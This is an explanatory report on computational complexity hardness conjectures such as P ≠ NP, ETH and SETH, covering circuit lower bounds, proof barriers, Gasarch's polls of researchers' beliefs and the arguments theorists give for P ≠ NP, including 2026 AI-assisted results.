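# How confident complexity theorists are in hardness conjectures, and how often they have been right

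## What is a hardness conjecture, and why are so few of them proved?

Computational complexity theory is the study of how much time, memory or hardware a computer needs to solve a problem. Theorists can show that a problem is easy by giving a fast algorithm for it, but to show that it is hard they must prove that no fast algorithm exists. They have often been unable to do this, so they rely on hardness conjectures, which are unproved statements that some problem has no algorithm faster than a stated bound. The best known is P ≠ NP, open since 1971. The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed it as unsolved in early December 2026, as Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* reported, although AI systems had by then produced proofs about several related conjectures.

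### P, NP and 3-SAT

P is the class of yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n⁵. NP is the class of yes/no problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore the proof and solve the problem itself. Nobody knows whether the two classes are the same.

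The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a formula of three-part clauses true. Take

(x or y or z) and (not x or y or z) and (not x or not y or not z).

If x is false and y is true, all three clauses are true whatever z is. So the answer is "yes", and that choice of values is a proof that a reader can check in a few seconds. Each clause rules out exactly one of the eight possible settings of x, y and z (the first rules out "all false"), so five settings satisfy this formula. If a formula contained all eight possible clauses on these variables, no setting would satisfy it and the answer would be "no". Three variables have few enough settings to check by hand, but a hundred variables have about 10³⁰.

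The definition of NP requires only that "yes" answers be quick to check, and "no" answers can be much harder to establish in practice. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a short round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Anyone with the data could add up its length. Proving that no shorter trip exists took researchers another fourteen months and, according to Eurasia Review, the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on a single computer.

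3-SAT owes its central place to reductions. A reduction is a polynomial-time translation that turns any instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, uses the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other (a "clique"). The formula above translates into a small version of that problem. There is one person for each of the nine entries in the clauses, and two people are friends unless they come from the same clause or contradict each other, as "x" and "not x" do. Three mutual friends are then one entry from each clause, all of which can be true together. Here "y" from the first clause and "not x" from each of the other two form such a trio. A fast algorithm for finding cliques would therefore give a fast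 algorithm for 3-SAT.

A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. 3-SAT, clique, map colouring with three colours and the travelling salesman problem are all NP-complete, as are tens of thousands of others by Fortnow's count. Either all NP-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms or none do.

P ≠ NP is a claim about the worst case as inputs grow ever longer, which differs from what an engineer means by "hard". Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and that even if P ≠ NP, software could still work well on the formulas people care about.

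### What theorists have proved and what they believe

A lower bound is a proof that every algorithm of some kind needs at least a stated amount of time, memory or hardware. Lower bounds are hard to prove because they must cover algorithms that nobody has thought of. For example, Fortnow notes that a proof of P ≠ NP would have to show, among other things, that no setting of a neural network's weights solves the clique problem. He writes that "we have no real way to understand computation."

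Some lower bounds exist. The most general is the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. It shows that computers can solve strictly more problems when given enough extra time. For instance, some problem solvable in time n³ has no algorithm that runs in time n². The proof constructs a machine that takes the text of a program as input, runs the program on that text for a limited number of steps, and then gives the opposite answer. No program that finishes within the limit can compute the same thing as this machine, because the two disagree when the input is the program's own text. Mathematicians call this technique diagonalization.

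The time hierarchy theorem shows that P is smaller than EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. NP contains P and is contained in EXP, so it must differ from at least one of them. Most theorists would say it differs from both, but no one has proved either.

The other main approach to proving P ≠ NP uses circuits. A circuit is a loop-free network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one, and its size is the number of gates. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each length. Any polynomial-time algorithm can be converted into a family of circuits of polynomial size. Showing that some problem in NP needs circuits whose size grows faster than every polynomial would therefore prove P ≠ NP.

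Almost every function from n bits to one bit needs on the order of 2ⁿ/n gates, because there are so many functions and so few small circuits. But this counting argument does not identify any particular function that needs that many. The bounds proved for particular functions in NP are much smaller, as Li and Yang (2021) set out in *3.1n − o(n) Circuit Lower Bounds for Explicit Functions*. Blum proved a bound of roughly 3n gates in 1984, and it was not improved for over thirty years, until Find and colleagues raised the coefficient from 3 to 3 + 1/86. Li and Yang reached 3.1n, and remarked that nobody could rule out that every function in NP has circuits of size 10n.

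The record has risen slightly since then. Yianni and Allahyar (2026), in *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT*, credit Mishra and Santhanam with a bound of 4n, less a logarithmic term, for a function in P. They themselves prove that 3-SAT, under one particular way of writing formulas as bits, needs about 17/7, or 2.43, gates per input bit, up from an elementary bound of one. So the best proved bound for any explicit function in NP is around 4,000 gates for an input of 1,000 bits. Almost all functions on 1,000 bits need something like 10²⁹⁸ gates, and most theorists believe that 3-SAT needs more than polynomially many.

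The method behind these bounds, gate elimination, helps explain why they are so small. Suppose a circuit computes the parity of n bits, that is, whether the number of ones is odd. Fixing one input bit to 0 makes at least one gate unnecessary, so we can remove it. The remaining circuit still computes the parity of the other bits, so we can repeat the step n − 1 times, and the original circuit must have had at least n − 1 gates. Researchers get better bounds by choosing the function and what to fix more cleverly, so that each step removes three or more gates, but the case analysis gets long. Each step still depends on only a small neighbourhood of the circuit. Li and Yang say that proving a faster-than-linear bound this way seems hopeless, and they cite a formal result on the method's limits.

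Theorists do much better when they restrict the circuits. Clique, for example, needs exponentially many gates if the circuit may use only AND and OR. That model is weak, and nobody has found a way to extend the bound to ordinary circuits. Theorists have also proved exponential bounds for unrestricted circuits, but for harder problems, none of which is known to be in NP. *The Pattern Basis Approach to Circuit Complexity* (2016) mentions one such bound from 1974 for a natural problem in logic.

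### Three barriers to a proof

The gap exists partly because several families of argument provably cannot close it. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, lists the three barriers theorists usually name: relativization (Baker, Gill and Solovay, 1975), natural proofs (Razborov and Rudich, 1994) and algebrization (Aaronson and Wigderson, 2008).

An oracle is an imaginary device that answers any question of one fixed kind in a single step. Baker, Gill and Solovay constructed one oracle that makes P and NP equal when every computer has access to it, and another that makes them different. A proof relativizes if it still works whatever oracle the computers are given. The proof of the time hierarchy theorem relativizes because its contrary machine runs another program and flips the answer without looking at how the program works. A relativizing argument cannot prove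 P ≠ NP, because it would also prove it with the first oracle, where the two are equal. It cannot prove P = NP either, because the second oracle makes them different.

The natural proofs barrier applies to one strategy for proving that a function in NP needs large circuits. The strategy is to find a general test which certifies, from the full table of a function's values, that the function needs large circuits, and then to show that some function in NP passes. Razborov and Rudich looked at tests that are reasonably quick to run on the table and that a fair share of random functions pass. Any such test could be used to break the pseudorandom functions that cryptographers rely on. Small circuits compute these functions, but they look random to any efficient observer. The test would distinguish them from random functions, which often pass, because functions with small circuits never do. The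 strategy therefore fails if secure pseudorandom functions exist. The blog post *A Panel On P vs. NP* (2017) gives the example of the discrete logarithm, a problem on which some cryptography rests. A natural proof that it is hard for circuits would itself yield smaller circuits for it.

Algebrization is a barrier to a method that had seemed to get around the first barrier, relativization. Around 1990 theorists began turning logical formulas into polynomials, replacing "and" by multiplication and so on, and evaluating those polynomials at numbers other than 0 and 1. They used this method to prove theorems that fail in some oracle worlds, so it does not relativize. Aaronson and Wigderson then considered worlds where one of the two complexity classes being compared can use a polynomial extension of the oracle as well as the oracle itself. The theorems of the 1990s still hold in these worlds,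 but P ≠ NP holds in some and fails in others. Polynomials and diagonalization, used only in those ways, therefore cannot settle whether P ≠ NP.

All three barriers limit methods of proof and are not evidence about whether P = NP. Relativization and algebrization also obstruct proofs of P = NP. The natural proofs barrier cannot support P = NP, because it exists only if secure pseudorandom functions do, and they do not exist if P = NP. One reader did treat the barriers as evidence in a comment under the panel report, noting that "vast swaths" of proofs of P ≠ NP were ruled out while the space of possible algorithms was hardly explored. A proof can also avoid a barrier. Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP in November 2026, and the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson judged in Aaronson (2026), *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, that their final step,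 a diagonalization, should let them evade the natural proofs barrier.

### Stronger and weaker conjectures

P ≠ NP is the weakest of a group of related conjectures. Each of the others implies it.

| Conjecture | Claim | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) | For every ε > 0 there is a clause width k such that no algorithm decides k-SAT on n variables in time 2^((1−ε)n) | Refuted |
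| Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) | For some c > 0, no algorithm decides 3-SAT on n variables in time 2^(cn) | Refuted |
| NP lacks small circuits | Some problem in NP has no circuits of polynomial size | Open |
| P ≠ NP | No NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm | Open |

SETH implies ETH, though the proof needs a theorem about breaking up long formulas into sparse ones. ETH directly implies P ≠ NP, since any polynomial eventually falls below 2^(cn). The circuit conjecture also implies P ≠ NP, without relying on ETH, because any fast algorithm can be unrolled into small circuits. Whether P ≠ NP implies the circuit conjecture is open, since 3-SAT might have small circuits for every input length that no single fast algorithm can produce.

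Theorists adopt stronger conjectures because they imply more. P ≠ NP implies that clique has no polynomial-time algorithm. ETH also implies that trying all groups of k vertices is essentially the best possible way to find a clique of size k. But a stronger conjecture has more ways to be false. If A implies B, nobody can consistently consider A more probable than B. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow called SETH and some other popular assumptions "quite strong" and wrote that theorists could not be completely confident in them.

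A 2017 commenter on the panel report used the same ordering to argue that anyone who hoped for P = NP had a much easier target in SETH, since P = NP would also make SETH false. He was unsure about SETH but found ETH very plausible. In October 2026 OpenAI published a refutation of ETH, and so of SETH, with a proof checked by computer in the Lean language. Fortnow described the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). He stressed that the consequences people had drawn from ETH and SETH may still be true, though the two conjectures no longer support them.

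The failure of ETH also lowered confidence in P ≠ NP somewhat. Suppose a theorist had put P ≠ NP at 97% and ETH at 60%. Since ETH implies P ≠ NP, that leaves a 37% chance that P ≠ NP but ETH fails, out of a 40% chance that ETH fails at all. Once ETH is refuted, the theorist's confidence in P ≠ NP should therefore fall to 37/40, or 92.5%. For the same starting confidence in P ≠ NP, the drop is larger if the theorist was more confident in ETH. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP by two percentage points after the news.

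Four other conjectures recur in this report. The polynomial hierarchy is an infinite sequence of classes built on top of NP, and the conjecture that it does not collapse to some finite level is stronger than P ≠ NP, because P = NP would collapse the whole hierarchy to P. P = BPP is a conjecture of easiness, that ordinary algorithms can solve in polynomial time any problem that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with small error. Strong enough circuit lower bounds would prove it (*Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds*, 2026). The Unique Games Conjecture (UGC) is a claim about a type of constraint problem, and it implies that many optimisation problems are NP-hard even to approximate beyond a certain factor. VP ≠ VNP is the algebraic relative mentioned above, in which circuits add and multiply numbers. Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's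 *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that it does not imply P ≠ NP, since algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones.

Some of these beliefs have now been settled, so we can ask how good theorists' judgement has been. The usual standard is calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the success rate. If theorists give 90% confidence to each of a hundred conjectures, they are well calibrated if about ninety turn out true and overconfident if only sixty do. A single outcome can't show how well calibrated they are, because even well-calibrated theorists should be wrong about one in ten of the claims they make with 90% confidence.

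Hardness conjectures are poorly suited to testing whether experts' confidence matches outcomes. Related conjectures tend to fail together. If ETH is false, so is SETH, so counting the two as separate misses overstates what anyone learned in October 2026. The test can also use only conjectures that have been settled, which may well differ from the rest. One clever algorithm is enough to refute a false hardness conjecture, but proving a true one requires a lower bound. For ordinary circuits, the best lower bound for any explicit function in NP is still about four gates per input bit.

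## What do the polls of researchers on P versus NP show?

The main record of what theorists believe about open hardness conjectures comes from three polls by William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. He published them in 2002, 2012 and 2019 in *SIGACT News*, a newsletter for theoretical computer scientists. Each time, a large majority of those who took a side said P ≠ NP. It is much harder to tell from his data how firmly they believed it.

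### How Gasarch ran the polls

Gasarch ran the first poll over six months by posting to theory newsgroups and emailing theorists whose addresses he had, and 100 people answered (Gasarch 2002, *The P=?NP Poll*). For the second, he emailed more than 200 theorists, posted the questions on his blog and got 152 replies (Gasarch 2012, *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 74*). People answered both polls in their own words. He avoided web forms so that they could reply, for example, that they hoped nobody would ever solve the problem.

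He gave this up for the third poll. In *P vs NP and Related Questions*, Gasarch invited readers of the newsletter to fill in a SurveyMonkey form and told them that instant, gut answers were welcome. He repeated the invitation on his blog that July, in *Soliciting answers for THIRD survey about P vs NP* (Gasarch 2018), and noted a big jump in responses within a day. *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* (Gasarch 2019) reports that 124 people took part. Most questions allowed only "yes" or "no" as answers, though people could also leave comments.

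None of the three polls used a random sample. People chose whether to answer, and nobody knows how many saw the invitations and ignored them. Some respondents also knew little about the subject. In 2012 the number theorist Underwood Dudley wrote that, being "unencumbered with any knowledge about the problem", he could confidently say P ≠ NP. In the third poll, 61 of the 94 people who gave their highest degree had a PhD.

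### Has belief in P ≠ NP grown?

| Answer | 2002 | 2012 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | 61 | 126 | 109 |
| P = NP | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Independent of the usual axioms | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| No opinion, don't know or don't care | 22 | 7 | 0 |
| Other | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All respondents | 100 | 152 | 124 |
| P ≠ NP, as a share of all respondents | 61% | 83% | 88% |
| P ≠ NP, as a share of those who chose a side | 87% | 91% | 88% |

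"Independent" means that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute P ≠ NP. The 2012 answers add up to 151, one fewer than the number of respondents, and Gasarch does not explain the difference.

Most of the rise in the second-to-last row, which people often quote as a trend, comes from a fall in the number of respondents who took neither side, from 30 in 2002 to 14 in 2012 and none in 2019. Lipton (2024), in *Guess Which Way?*, for instance, cites the row's 61%, 83% and 88% and says that confidence in P ≠ NP has been increasing. Among respondents who took a side, the shares are 87% (61 of 70), 91% (126 of 138) and 88% (109 of 124). Even if these had been random samples, each figure would have a margin of error between five and eight points, so the differences are too small to show a trend.

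"Independent" is arguably a real answer, and with those replies included, the shares are 82%, 88% and 88%. The six-point rise between the first two polls is also within the margin of error, and the share did not change in the third.

Gasarch thought the 22 people without an opinion in 2002 showed more uncertainty than he had expected. Avi Wigderson, a leading complexity theorist, was among those who declined to guess. He wrote that "we know too little of what is relevant", and he let the same reply stand ten years later. Other theorists may have made up their minds between 2002 and 2012, or the second poll may simply have reached different people.

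The change between 2012 and 2019 is easier to explain. Gasarch suspected that people faced with two boxes felt obliged to tick one, though he also wondered whether the field had matured. Only a few of the people who commented in 2019 seemed to prefer a third option.

The best evidence on whether individuals changed their minds comes from the 28 people who answered both of the first two polls. Of these, 24 said P ≠ NP both times. In the printed replies, one respondent gave up the view that P = NP, another adopted it, and a third went from P = NP to having no idea.

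Gasarch also counted the P ≠ NP supporters who volunteered some doubt. He found 7 of 61 in 2002 (11%) and 16 of 125 in 2012 (13%, though he printed 11% again). He concluded that their confidence had stayed about the same.

### How much more certain were the experts?

The most quoted figure from the third poll is that 99% of experts believe P ≠ NP, compared with 87% of everyone else, whom Gasarch calls "the masses". He defined the experts as people known to have thought seriously about the problem. Gasarch (2019), in *Third Poll on P vs NP and related Questions is out now!*, adds that he picked them by his own judgement. He did not publish their names or say how many there were.

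We can estimate the number of experts from Gasarch's other figures. If 99% of the experts and 87% of the rest make up 109 of the 124 respondents, there were about nine experts, or anywhere from 4 to 14 allowing for rounding. Even in a group of 14, one dissenter would be 7%, so 99% cannot be an exact share. Probably all of the experts said P ≠ NP, and Gasarch wrote 99% loosely. He seems to have done something similar with P = BPP, which 98% of experts believe according to the article and all of them according to the blog post.

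The other answers also give inconsistent group sizes. By the same arithmetic, the figures on P = BPP imply about a dozen experts, and those on graph isomorphism imply about thirty. Gasarch reports that 7% of experts answered "don't know" on graph isomorphism and on factoring, but his overall totals for those questions include only "yes" and "no" answers. He warns that his percentages are approximate.

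If there were about a dozen experts, their agreement is weaker evidence than "99%" suggests. Even if one in ten serious researchers thought P = NP, a random dozen would all believe P ≠ NP about 28% of the time.

In 2012 Gasarch counted as experts all respondents who had won one of six major prizes, such as the Turing Award, or belonged to the US National Academy of Science or Engineering. Of these 21 experts, 17 said P ≠ NP (two of them only weakly), two said P = NP and two did not know. That is 81% for P ≠ NP, or 89% of those who chose a side, which is about the same as for all respondents. His two attempts to isolate expert opinion therefore gave different results on whether experts are more certain than the rest. The 2012 attempt, which had the clearer method, found no difference.

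### What did respondents think about the other conjectures?

In the first two polls, respondents mentioned other conjectures only if they wanted to. In the third, Gasarch asked everyone about several of them. Two of the questions concern graph isomorphism and factoring, problems that nobody has placed in P or proved NP-complete. Graph isomorphism is the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their points. Factoring is the problem of breaking a whole number into primes, and much of today's cryptography depends on it being hard.

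| Statement | Answers | Yes | No | Yes, experts | Yes, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The polynomial hierarchy collapses | 103 | 15% | 85% | – | – |
| SAT has polynomial-size circuits | 99 | 9% | 91% | – | – |
| P = BPP | 94 | 65% | 35% | 98% | 60% |
| P = NP ∩ coNP | 98 | 28% | 72% | – | – |
| Graph isomorphism is in P | 108 | 48% | 52% | 70% | 40% |
| Factoring is in P | 108 | 35% | 65% | 31% | 35% |

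NP ∩ coNP is the class of problems for which both "yes" and "no" answers have proofs that are quick to check. Factoring, stated as a yes/no question, is one such problem. Paul Beame, a complexity theorist at the University of Washington, cited factoring as a reason to think the class is larger than P.

The answers on circuits show why we can't read these percentages as probabilities. The claim that SAT has no polynomial-size circuits is stronger than P ≠ NP, so it can't be more probable, yet 91% accepted it and 88% said P ≠ NP. The circuit figure was higher because only 8 of the 15 people who thought P = NP answered that question. But Gasarch reports that many people wrote in their comments that they were far less confident about circuits than about P ≠ NP.

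A few respondents contradicted themselves. Two of the ten P = NP supporters who answered the hierarchy question said it does not collapse, and two of the eight who answered the circuit question said SAT has no small circuits, although P = NP rules out both. Gasarch thought these people were confused. The wording may have contributed to the hierarchy answers. His invitation asked whether the hierarchy "is proper", meaning that it does not collapse, whereas his article reports answers to whether it does. Someone who misread the question would have given the opposite of their intended answer.

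Peter Shor asked in 2002 for a survey on whether P = BPP. In 2012 only 13 people brought the subject up, and all of them believed that P = BPP, meaning that randomised algorithms could be replaced by ordinary ones. In 2019, 33 of 94 said P ≠ BPP. This surprised Gasarch, who said that none of his friends doubted P = BPP. He suggested that either progress on removing randomness from algorithms had slowed or more non-experts had answered. The second explanation is favoured by the gap between experts, 98% of whom believed P = BPP, and others, 60% of whom did.

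The answers on graph isomorphism show the same pattern. In 2012, about two thirds of those who mentioned the problem thought it was in P. László Babai then found an algorithm for it that runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is only slightly slower than polynomial. At least one respondent, Fred Green, said this had made people more optimistic, but in 2019 the share who thought the problem was in P fell to 48%. Among the experts it was 70%, close to the 2012 figure. The people who commented on graph isomorphism in 2012 had probably thought about it, while the 2019 answers included many from people who had not.

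The share of respondents who thought factoring was in P barely changed, from 38% in 2012 (8 of the 21 who mentioned it) to 35% in 2019. Experts and non-experts gave similar answers, and Gasarch noted that neither group was confident. In *My Answers to My P vs NP Poll* (2019), Gasarch said that factoring was probably the question he was least sure about.

He also asked what a solution would change in practice. Of 118 people, 68 thought a proof of P = NP would have a big effect on practical computing and 50 did not. For a proof of P ≠ NP, only 22 of 116 expected a big effect. Some respondents thought that even if P = NP, the algorithm for NP-complete problems might be too slow to use. Theorists call an algorithm "galactic" if it is faster than other algorithms only on inputs too large ever to occur. Mitch Harris expected an algorithm for NP-complete problems to be slightly less impractical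 than that, and called it "interplanetary". Scott Aaronson expected a practical impact, but from the new ideas in the proof rather than the result itself.

### Three sages at the door

In the third poll, Gasarch asked respondents who believed P ≠ NP to imagine that three experts they trusted told them someone had settled the problem, but not which way. He then asked them to guess the answer. Of the 89 people who responded, 72 (about 80%) stayed with P ≠ NP and 17 switched to P = NP.

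Switching can be rational, because many theorists think a clever algorithm could be found at any time if P = NP, but that a proof is a long way off if P ≠ NP. For them, learning that the problem had been solved would be evidence for P = NP. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely a solution would be now if P = NP than if P ≠ NP.

Suppose a theorist is 97% confident that P ≠ NP, or odds of about 32 to 1. If she thinks a solution this year is ten times more likely if P = NP than if P ≠ NP, news of a solution cuts her odds to about 3.2 to 1. She is still 76% confident that P ≠ NP, so she does not switch. If she thinks it is fifty times more likely, her confidence falls to 39% and she switches.

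The 80/20 split therefore depends on how people weigh their confidence that P ≠ NP against how hard they think it would be to prove. Someone who switches may be extremely confident that P ≠ NP but even more convinced that nobody is close to a proof. Gasarch, for example, believes P ≠ NP, but said he would conclude from the visit that P = NP. David Zuckerman had reasoned the same way about factoring in the second poll. He guessed that it is not in P, but said that if someone settled the question in his lifetime, he would guess the opposite, because that would be easier to prove.

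The choice of sages also affected the result. All three are complexity theorists, and several respondents said they assumed the sages believed P ≠ NP. Lance Fortnow answered that complexity theorists would have proved P ≠ NP, but that his answer might change if the sages were three experts on algorithms. András Salamon would have switched if they had been researchers who take P = NP seriously. Gasarch considered using a mixed group next time, until one of his proofreaders pointed out that the question would then measure which sages people respect more.

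### What did the polls leave out?

Gasarch never asked people how likely they thought P ≠ NP was, so a respondent who was 55% sure counted the same as one who was 99.9% sure. In the 2012 replies, for example, the cryptographer Boaz Barak was "almost certain" that P ≠ NP, while Ryan Williams, now at MIT, leaned towards it but would not bet anything significant on it.

Votes for P = NP are also hard to interpret, since a few of the nine people who chose it in 2002 said they did so just to be contrary. Moshe Vardi mentioned in the first two polls that Ron Fagin, another theorist, had once collected bets on the outcome. The odds on those bets would have been more useful here than the votes, but Gasarch's articles do not give them.

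The polls can't test calibration directly. An 88% majority for P ≠ NP means that 88% of respondents chose that answer, not that they gave it an 88% chance. If every respondent had thought P ≠ NP was 70% likely, all of them would have chosen it, and the result would have been 100%.

The second gap is that none of the polls asked about ETH or SETH. In 2019 Beame commented that researchers had "a lot riding on SETH" and that it seemed plausible that P ≠ NP but SETH is false. He suggested asking people about both hypotheses, and Gasarch replied that he would do so in his next poll if someone reminded him.

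Gasarch did not ask about ETH, the Unique Games Conjecture or VP ≠ VNP, so all we have on ETH are remarks that people happened to make. Among the 72 replies that he printed in 2012, at least four people said that SAT requires exponential time, and two of them, Jeremy Hurwitz and Ryan O'Donnell, endorsed ETH by name. At least two people disagreed. Oliver Kullmann called it "clearly false", and Ernie Croot expected NP-complete problems to take a time somewhere between polynomial and exponential. Williams wrote that nobody could rule out even a linear-time algorithm for SAT, and when ETH was refuted in October 2026, he described himself as a prominent sceptic in AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). We can't tell from six or seven comments how many theorists believed ETH before its refutation, or how strongly.

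There seems to have been no poll of researchers since Gasarch's third. He wrote in 2019 that he might run another if P versus NP was still open in ten years. The posts that Fortnow and Gasarch published in *Computational Complexity* between late October and 19 November 2026 discussed the refutation of ETH and other AI results, but did not announce a fourth poll.

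## Why do most theorists believe P ≠ NP, and how high do they put the odds?

Gasarch's polls counted votes, and most of the reasons behind those votes are in print elsewhere, most fully in Aaronson's writing. His *Reasons to believe* (2006) gave ten arguments for P ≠ NP. In 2014 he replaced that list with *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*, an essay built around a single argument.

He wrote the essay against the physicist Luboš Motl, who argued that discrete mathematics has no partial evidence, so the odds are about even until there is a proof. In the comments, the mathematician Greg Kuperberg replied with the example of 8^173687 − 7^173687, a number with about 157,000 digits. Nobody had proved it prime, but it had repeatedly passed the Miller–Rabin test. A composite number passes one round of that test at most a quarter of the time, so its chance of passing twenty rounds is less than one in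 a trillion.

Discrete mathematics allows evidence short of proof. Kuperberg's kind of evidence has a known error rate, but the evidence for P ≠ NP does not, so theorists have to judge how surprising each observation would be if P = NP. Gowers (2023) traces this way of reasoning to rules set out by the mathematician George Pólya, which now look like a form of Bayesian updating.

### Fifty years of failed search

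One argument for P ≠ NP is that nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, though people were looking before the term existed. *Could We Have Felt Evidence For SDP ≠ P?* (Lipton and Regan, 2014) quotes a version of this argument from Aram Harrow, a quantum computing researcher, who says that before theorists understood NP-completeness, thousands of researchers in unrelated fields were "unwittingly all trying" to put 3-SAT into P. Aaronson pointed out that practitioners in industry had fast methods for linear programming and for testing primes long before theorists proved that those problems were in P. They wanted fast methods for NP-complete problems just as much and did not find them.

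These failures are not independent, because every NP-complete problem can be translated into every other. In 1977 Leonard Berman and Juris Hartmanis showed that all the NP-complete problems known at the time match up one to one, instance by instance, under fast translations in both directions. A thousand failures on a thousand such problems are therefore closer to a thousand failures on one problem. The attempts may not have differed much either. Harrow observes that seemingly independent researchers kept finding algorithms that relied on the same few kinds of structure. This may be because people have already found the most important algorithms, or because researchers all learned similar mathematics and missed the same things.

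How strongly the failure to find a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem supports P ≠ NP depends on how likely researchers were to miss one. Suppose a theorist starts from even odds, and let m be the chance that fifty years of searching would miss such an algorithm if one existed. Assume also that no one would have proved P ≠ NP by now even if it is true. The failed search then raises the odds on P ≠ NP to 1/m to 1. If m is 10%, confidence rises to 91%. To reach 97% on this argument alone, the theorist must put m at about 3%.

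Harrow's argument is hard to defend after 2026. His evidence was that nobody had found a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT, and in October OpenAI published one, disproving the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). In November Khanna, Putterman and Song posted a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest network that connects a set of points. According to Aaronson, theorists had wanted such an algorithm for decades, and his wife Dana Moshkovitz had spent about two years on it. AI systems supplied the main ideas for both algorithms, which improve only slightly on earlier ones but which human researchers had missed.

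Lipton and Regan add that most people were looking for algorithms they could use. For practical purposes n^20 is not much better than 2^n, so the search is weak evidence about whether SAT has an algorithm running in time n^(2^1000). Windows on Theory's *Reasons to care* (2013) mentions a common answer, that natural problems tend either to have algorithms running in time around n or n², or to seem to need exponential time. Aaronson likewise thought it unnatural for P to split into problems whose polynomial-time algorithms people can find and problems whose algorithms they can't.

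The pattern was always loose, since factoring fell between the two groups. Taken literally, it would now suggest that P = NP, because 3-SAT turns out not to need time 2^(cn) and so should be among the easy problems. Nobody seems to reason that way, but the pattern is a weaker argument against huge exponents than it was in 2013.

### Why not count the missing proof as well?

Aaronson argues that the failure to find a fast algorithm is better evidence for P ≠ NP than the failure to prove P ≠ NP is for P = NP, because the missing proof is easier to explain. If P = NP, it is hard to say why nobody has found the algorithm, whereas any proof of P ≠ NP has to get past the three barriers and be subtle enough to tell 3-SAT from 2-SAT, the easy version with two-part clauses.

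Theorists have also failed to prove much weaker statements. *our thoughts on pnp* (Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP, 2020) gives the example of algorithms that run for exponential time and can ask an NP oracle exponentially long questions. Nobody had proved that these algorithms can solve any problem that linear-size circuits cannot, so the lack of a proof that P ≠ NP is very weak evidence against it.

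The asymmetry that Aaronson relies on is real, but it comes from the barriers and not from the number of algorithms. Theorists often give a shorter explanation, which Computational Complexity's *NP is Hard* (2018) repeats, that a lower bound must rule out infinitely many algorithms. But a commenter on Computational Complexity (2026) pointed to the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a program ever stops. Proving that no algorithm solves it also means ruling out infinitely many algorithms, and the proof takes half a page. That proof is a diagonalization and it relativizes, so the same approach cannot settle P versus NP.

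### The invisible electric fence

Aaronson's 2014 argument starts from two families of problems inside NP, the NP-complete ones and the easy ones, each with tens of thousands of members. A single polynomial-time reduction from an NP-complete problem to an easy one would prove P = NP. Aaronson is impressed by how often researchers have come close to such a reduction without finding one, as if an "invisible electric fence" ran between the families.

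His main example is set cover, where the task is to pick as few sets as possible from a list so that together they contain every element. Suppose there are a million elements and the best choice uses 100 sets. The greedy method always takes the set that contains the most uncovered elements. Since 100 sets cover everything, at least one of them contains a hundredth or more of whatever remains, so each step leaves at most 99% of the remainder. After 1,375 steps, less than one element is left, so none are. The method therefore uses at most 1,375 sets, just under 13.8 times the best possible. In 1979, Václav Chvátal published the general guarantee, a factor of ln n for n elements, which is about 13.8 for a million.

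Hardness proofs approach the same number from below. They translate a 3-SAT formula into a set cover problem that has a small cover if the formula is satisfiable and only much larger covers if it isn't. Using the numbers above, suppose that 100 sets are enough if the formula is satisfiable, and that otherwise at least 1,312 are needed, which is 0.95 × 13.8 × 100. An algorithm that always came within 0.9 ln n of the best would return at most 1,243 sets for a satisfiable formula, so we could tell from the number of sets whether the formula was satisfiable. The greedy algorithm guarantees only 1,375, which isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. Theorists have proved such a gap for every factor (1 − ε) ln n, though only for large enough inputs.

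The greedy algorithm for Set Cover finds a solution within a factor of about ln n of the best one, and a polynomial-time algorithm that improved this factor by 1% would prove P = NP. So would a proof that it is NP-hard to get within a factor 1% above ln n, because greedy already does that and could then be used to solve 3-SAT. Neither has been found, and Aaronson asks why algorithms and hardness proofs should stop at exactly the same factor if P = NP.

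3-SAT has a similar threshold. A random setting of the variables satisfies seven eighths of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to beat that fraction by any fixed amount, even on formulas where some setting satisfies every clause.

One weakness of the argument is that the guarantees of the best known algorithms do not always match the thresholds at which NP-hardness has been proved. In the maximum cut problem, the aim is to split a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The best known efficient algorithm guarantees 0.878 of the optimum, but NP-hardness has been proved only for guarantees above 0.941. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that the threshold is 0.878, so the match in this case depends on another conjecture.

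The points where algorithms and hardness results meet may also have an explanation that doesn't involve P ≠ NP. Prasad Raghavendra showed in 2008 that, for a large family of constraint problems, an input on which the standard algorithm does badly can be turned into a proof that doing better is as hard as unique games. Because these hardness proofs are built from the algorithm's bad inputs, it is less surprising that the two limits match.

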